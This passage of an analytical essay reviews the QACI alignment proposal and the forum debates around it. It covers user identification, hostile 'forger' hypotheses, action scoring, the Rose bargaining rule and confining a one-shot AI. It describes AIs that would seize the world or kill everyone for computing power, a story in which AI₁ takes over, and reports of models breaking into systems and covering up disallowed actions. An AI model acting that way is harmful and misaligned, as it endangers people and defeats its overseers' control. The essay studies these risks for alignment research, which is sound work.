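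Demski would have the AI stay uncertain about which kind of counterfactual is right and be guided by how humans would want it to reason, much as it should with their values. The formalization averages over many ways to replace the file, but it weights them by simplicity, speed and shared history, not by human judgment. Leake thought that accuracy should be enough, and that building human intentions into this part of the reasoning would be difficult and plausibly unnecessary. Demski's approach would be safer if the weights are wrong, though Demski acknowledged that managing the uncertainty raises its own complex questions.

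### Finding the user through the AI's computer

In a later comment, Leake mentioned a simpler version, "QACI 2". It would identify the user as whatever is interacting with the computer that runs the AI, so there would be no random file to find. Copying Cindy's gigabyte would then achieve nothing, although a forger might try to simulate the AI's computer with a false user.

Leake had planned to post QACI 2 "somewhat soon" but doesn't seem to have published anything under that name. The closest thing is Leake's *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, which may have come before or after the comment. It describes a chatbot that models whoever is typing to it. Every second, the chatbot outputs its best guess at what the user's past self would add to the conversation after a long reflection. The model of the user can be inexact as long as it fits what the user has typed so far and describes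 someone who would hand control back to the real user if given power.

Forgery is still a problem because the AI needs some initial weighting of possible users. A hypothetical agent could behave exactly like Cindy in the chat, then act against her once the AI relied on it. Leake calls this kind of corruption a "strong crux" of designing a goal, and proposes weighting hypotheses about what the user believes instead of weighting programs. For example, a user might say they are 95% sure that the moon is smaller than the Earth, and equally sure that the Earth is smaller than the sun. The AI could infer that they probably also believe the moon is smaller than the sun.

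Leake hopes that a sincere person's beliefs will be simpler than an impostor's. The proposal is a sketch, and Leake describes its formulas as "mostly pseudomath". Leake also suspects that weighting rules of inference by their complexity, one way to make the beliefs logically consistent, would just bring back the weighted programs that the proposal was meant to avoid.

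## How does the AI get from the person's answers to an action, and could such an AI be built?

In Leake's story, the last Cindy returns a utility function and the AI starts maximizing it. In the later mathematics, she instead returns an action-scoring function, which gives every action the AI could take a score between 0 and 1. An action is a string of bits, and the builders decide in advance how to use it. In Leake's dialogue, they might run it as a Linux command.

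### From a text file to an action

The search for Cindy's answer produces a text file, which the formula evaluates as mathematics if possible. In Leake and Persson, for example, "1+2" evaluates to 3, while "hello" evaluates to nothing, so the formula ignores it.

Cindy's final answer has to describe a function that returns a score for each action. The formula gives this function the question, the two collections of data about Earth, the current world hypothesis and the place where the formula found the question. She could therefore write a function that works out what each action would lead to in that world and scores the result, instead of rating actions one at a time.

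Nobody has to carry out these calculations in full, so Cindy can ask for ones that no computer could finish. For example, she could write an expression for whether some theorem is true, and have its value appear in the text the next Cindy reads. Leake describes this as giving the reflection a mathematical oracle.

The formula then combines the scoring functions from all the hypotheses into one, called Score. AI₀ receives Score, outputs one action and halts, and the builders run the action. Score is a fixed mathematical function that takes no input from the world, so AI₀ can't tamper with it and can only make better or worse guesses about it.

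Leake and Persson considered asking for a utility function over worlds, but they didn't see how it would help, even in making the answer easier to guess.

### Why only one action?

Leake argues in *one shot AI delegating embedded agency and decision theory* that an AI limited to one action loses nothing in principle, because the action can be the code of another AI that runs continuously. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the action could also be a request to run the same AI again with different inputs.

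A one-shot AI should also be simpler to build. An AI that acts over time has to understand that it is part of the world it is changing, a problem researchers call embedded agency. If its goal is to make its future inputs look like those of a nice world, the easiest way to succeed is to tamper with the inputs. AI₀ avoids this because its task is to consider the whole world from outside and find which string of bits, placed in that world, would lead to the best result.

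The best string is probably a program for AI₁, which will have to survive in the world and keep its goal intact while improving itself. AI₀ therefore has to work out how AI₁ should handle embedded agency, even if AI₀ doesn't know that it exists in a world. Human researchers haven't solved this problem, so the plan relies on AI₀ being much better at it than they are.

Leake is less sure that AI₀ can also take over the choice of a decision theory, the rules an agent uses to choose between actions. It may be enough for the users inside the reflection to choose a theory and score actions by it.

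### Guessing at a goal nobody can compute

Score depends on every universe that a computer could run, so no machine can calculate it. Leake replies that people already make good guesses about things they can't calculate exactly. In the dialogue, the scientist Ritsuko imagines computing universes forward from simple beginnings until one contains the room where she is talking to the teenager Shinji. An exact answer to whether Shinji is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle would require the entire history of the universe, but anyone who knows him can guess.

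Leake expects an AI smarter than us to guess at least as well as we do. If it lacks our intuition about other people, it can ask some of them. Only AI₁ can do this, though, because AI₀ has to work from a fixed set of data.

Ritsuko's example is also easier than the real task. We have a lifetime of practice at guessing what people are thinking, and we often find out whether we were right. An AI can't check its guesses about how a thousand years of imagined reflection would end, because nobody will ever see it happen. It might still get the broad features right, for example that Cindy wouldn't want everyone to die. AI₀ may not need much more than that, because AI₁ can keep working on the same question with more data and computing power.

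Leake explained how the AI should handle its remaining uncertainty in a forum exchange with a commenter called Strawberry Calm, who had posted a description of QACI in the hope of being corrected. In Strawberry Calm's version, the AI finds its single best model of Cindy's reflection, asks that model for a goal and pursues it. Leake objected that this throws away the uncertainty too early. The AI should instead choose the action A that maximizes

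Σ P(M) × U(M, A), summed over all models M

Here P(M) is the probability that model M is right, and U(M, A) is the score that action A gets from the function that M returns. Suppose there are two models and two actions:

| Action | Score under M₁ (probability 0.6) | Score under M₂ (probability 0.4) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the AI used only M₁, the more likely model, it would pick a and have a 40% chance of doing something worthless. By averaging over both models, it instead picks b, which is nearly as good under M₁ and far better under M₂.

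### When some of the models are hostile

Strawberry Calm worried that averaging also lets bad hypotheses influence decisions. If 5% of the probability goes to hypotheses in which the answer comes from something hostile, such as the forgers in the previous section, those hypotheses influence every decision. Strawberry Calm suggested drawing one hypothesis at random and taking the action it scores highest, which gives a 95% chance of a decision with no hostile influence, but wasn't sure that this was safer.

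An example shows what is at stake:

| Action | Friendly score (95%) | Hostile score (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| y | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.957 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

Averaging picks y, so the friendly side always loses 0.04. Drawing at random picks x 95% of the time and z, a catastrophe, the other 5%. Because every score lies between 0 and 1, a hostile 5% can lower the friendly side's score by at most about 0.053 under averaging. Strawberry Calm's version allowed scores of any size, so a hostile function could outweigh all the others with enormous scores.

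Averaging therefore looks better if the 5% figure is right. Friendly users could protect themselves further by scoring every acceptable action 1 and every other action 0. But Strawberry Calm considered 5% a conservative estimate. If forgers held 60% of the weight, averaging would give them nearly everything, while a random draw would still leave a 40% chance of a good outcome.

Strawberry Calm would also make the draw only once. An AI that drew again for every decision would more likely than not pick a hostile hypothesis within 14 decisions. A one-shot AI avoids this because it makes only one decision.

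### Asking for actions directly

Strawberry Calm also asked why Cindy should write a scoring function at all. The AI could describe a plan and ask her how good it is, then choose the plan with the highest rating. Or it could describe its situation and ask her what to do. Either way, she would only have to think about the plan or situation described to her.

The first suggestion has a serious drawback: an AI that searches for the plan with the highest rating will find whichever description best persuades Cindy, and that may not describe a good plan. Leake's dialogue raises the danger of the AI choosing a question that manipulates the user, and avoids it by fixing the opening question in advance. Asking Cindy what to do is safer, because the AI isn't searching for a text that gets a particular response. But this approach would need a new reflection for every decision, whereas Leake prefers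 to use QACI once, to get a better AI started.

If the set of possible actions were infinite, there might be no best action, because for each one there could be another that scores higher. Leake and Persson avoid this by making the set finite, though two actions can still tie for first place.

### Can an answer refer to QACI itself?

The most technical objection is about the language Cindy writes her answers in. She must be able to call QACI again, so the language needs a way to refer to QACI. But what QACI returns depends on what her answers mean. Strawberry Calm argued that no language can define the meaning of all its own expressions in this way, and cited Tarski's theorem that a formal language of this kind can't define truth for its own sentences.

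Suppose the answer has to be 0 or 1, and Cindy always writes "1 − QACI", calling QACI on the same question. Neither value works, because QACI should return what her answer evaluates to, and her answer evaluates to 1 if QACI returns 0 and to 0 if QACI returns 1.

This problem arises when a call depends on its own result. The chain of three calls in the story avoids it because the last Cindy returns a finished function and the values pass back up the chain. Strawberry Calm suggests having many versions of QACI, arranged in levels, and letting each Cindy call only the levels below her own. Every chain then has to end. Numbering the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on would set a maximum length in advance, which Leake wanted to avoid. But the first Cindy could be on a level above all the finite ones and choose any finite level for the next call. The chain could then be as long as she liked and would still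 end.

This looks like a gap that a careful definition could close. Leake and Persson assume that a suitable way of evaluating answers exists, but they don't build one. The thread ends with Strawberry Calm's objections and an offer to discuss them on a call, so it doesn't include Leake's view of the repair.

### A bargaining rule against threats

The scoring functions could be averaged, but Leake and Persson also suggest combining them with Rose, a bargaining rule by a researcher who posts as Diffractor, to make it harder to use scoring functions as threats. For example, a forger could submit a function that gives the highest score to whatever people would hate most. Users who anticipated this might change their own scores to appease the forger.

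Under some established bargaining rules, players who invent a machine for torturing the others have to be offered a better deal. Under Rose, giving players the power to destroy what others value doesn't change anyone's share. One reader gave the example of a baker who can either give Alice a loaf or throw it away. Alice pays one cent under Rose, because the baker gains nothing by throwing the loaf away. To make a living, the baker has to agree on a price before baking.

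Diffractor proved that Rose is the only solution with the desired properties in a simple case, where one player acts freely and the other can only pay. But some of Diffractor's thought experiments suggested that Rose still wasn't resistant enough to threats. It would also need adapting to QACI, which has a vast number of scoring functions with different weights. Leake and Persson mark Rose as a "maybe".

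Leake's dialogue mentions some simpler options, such as making extreme scores count for less or giving each function a fixed number of points to divide among all the actions. Any of these rules might limit the influence of a small group of forgers, but none identifies which functions came from Cindy.

### Nobody knows how to build it

The second program in the story launches an AI that pursues whatever formula it receives. A commenter pointed out that nobody has any idea how to write that program, and thought deciding what to do with it was the easy part. Leake disagreed, asking "if you have that, what do you do then?" The commenter expected that by the time anyone could build it, the world would probably have ended, or research on AIs that accept correction would have led to better approaches.

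Leake calls the missing piece "formal inner alignment" and expects it to be much easier than getting an AI to adopt a goal stated in ordinary language, because AI₀ only has to do its best at a mathematical problem. But progress on it could also help someone build a powerful agent with a terrible goal, so Leake asks people with ideas to make contact privately and publish nothing. This precaution is reasonable if Leake is right about the danger, but it gives outsiders little reason to share the optimism.

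The dialogue dismisses work on language models, calling it "as impressive as you can get short of something that kills everyone". By 2026 such models were working as agents, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that some had broken into real computer systems during security tests, partly through "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Models have thus become much more impressive and agentic than those of 2023 without killing everyone, although Leake could answer that they still don't pursue one coherent goal. Leake's doubts about training good behaviour into models have held up better. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported from inside Anthropic that Claude and other AI systems had also tried to cover up disallowed actions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that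 a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same on realistic tests as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs. However, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, describe fixes for ten failures, including deception, that carried over to new tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger. None of this tests QACI, since these models weren't trained to pursue a formula. But a model trained to pursue one might likewise do so only in situations that resemble its training, and then even a sound formula would be little use.

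### Would it behave well at first?

In the story, AI₁ takes over the world while it is still working out what Cindy would want. One reader thought anyone who could get an AI to do this safely would probably have solved alignment already. Leake replied that the AI's carefulness should follow from its early guesses about its goal, so nobody has to add it separately.

The reader wasn't reassured, and said that humans have the goal of making more humans but came close to destroying themselves with nuclear weapons. Another commenter answered that humans have no such goal, so the comparison is poor. But the worry doesn't depend on the comparison. Averaging over models makes AI₁ careful about actions that score badly under a fair share of them, but it gives no protection if all the early models leave out the same thing. Leake hoped there might be ways to check the quality of the guesses before launching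 the AI, but didn't describe any.

Someone who had come to support the plan after long conversations with Leake had the opposite fear, that the AI might do nothing forever because its goal depends entirely on one strange file and it might never be certain that an action would help. The expected-score rule should mostly prevent this, because AI₀ only has to pick the action with the best expected score, even if it is uncertain. Doing nothing is scored like any other action, and it scores badly if another AI is about to kill everyone.

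### Keeping AI₀ in its box

AI₀ aims to find an action with a high score and has no direct concern for the world around it. According to Leake's dialogue, it would, given the chance, take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power for its search, and might accidentally destroy itself in the process. The builders therefore have to confine it so strictly that it can affect things only through its one output and can't exploit a flaw in its software or hardware while it is still thinking.

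Keeping AI₀ in the box would be hard, because it has to be clever enough to design a safe superintelligence. The box also stops protecting the builders once they run the action. From then on, their safety depends on Score being right and on AI₀ having guessed it well. Leake lists better confinement as an open problem, along with the alternative of making AI₀ care about its side effects.

### Does it work only at extreme capability?

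A commenter on the dialogue thought that an AI under these constraints would have to be strongly superintelligent before it could do anything useful. They wanted a plan with a "capabilities dial" that people could turn up just far enough to save the world. Ideally, the AI would be something like a friendly superhero, only slightly smarter than us, that used biotechnology or computer security to end the immediate danger and left the deep problems for later, whereas AI₀ would have to solve them first. The commenter admitted that they knew of no plan for building the superhero that didn't seem doomed either.

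Someone on the Orthogonal side had given a partial answer in another thread. Because QACI now scores actions, a weaker AI could avoid an immediate takeover by outputting something modest, such as a textbook from the future or advice that people can read. But the AI would still have to guess which textbook Cindy's reflection would approve of, and human readers might miss a subtle mistake in it.

The dialogue's only other commenter asked whether AI₀ has to maximize anything, or whether it could settle for a decent chance of saving the world and so avoid an extreme solution that nobody foresaw. Nobody replied, but QACI seems to allow the second option. Cindy could give a score of 1 to every action with, say, at least a 90% chance of success. AI₀ might then choose any of them, so her definition of success would have to exclude the disastrous ones.

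The person who wanted a plan that degrades gracefully also proposed trying the method on easier problems first, such as getting an AI to accept correction or to maximize diamonds. Orthogonal replied that diamonds are the harder target, which is a fair objection to that example but doesn't rule out smaller tests. The Game of Life grid in Leake's dialogue is simple enough that researchers could calculate the right answers to some small problems and compare them with a limited AI's guesses.
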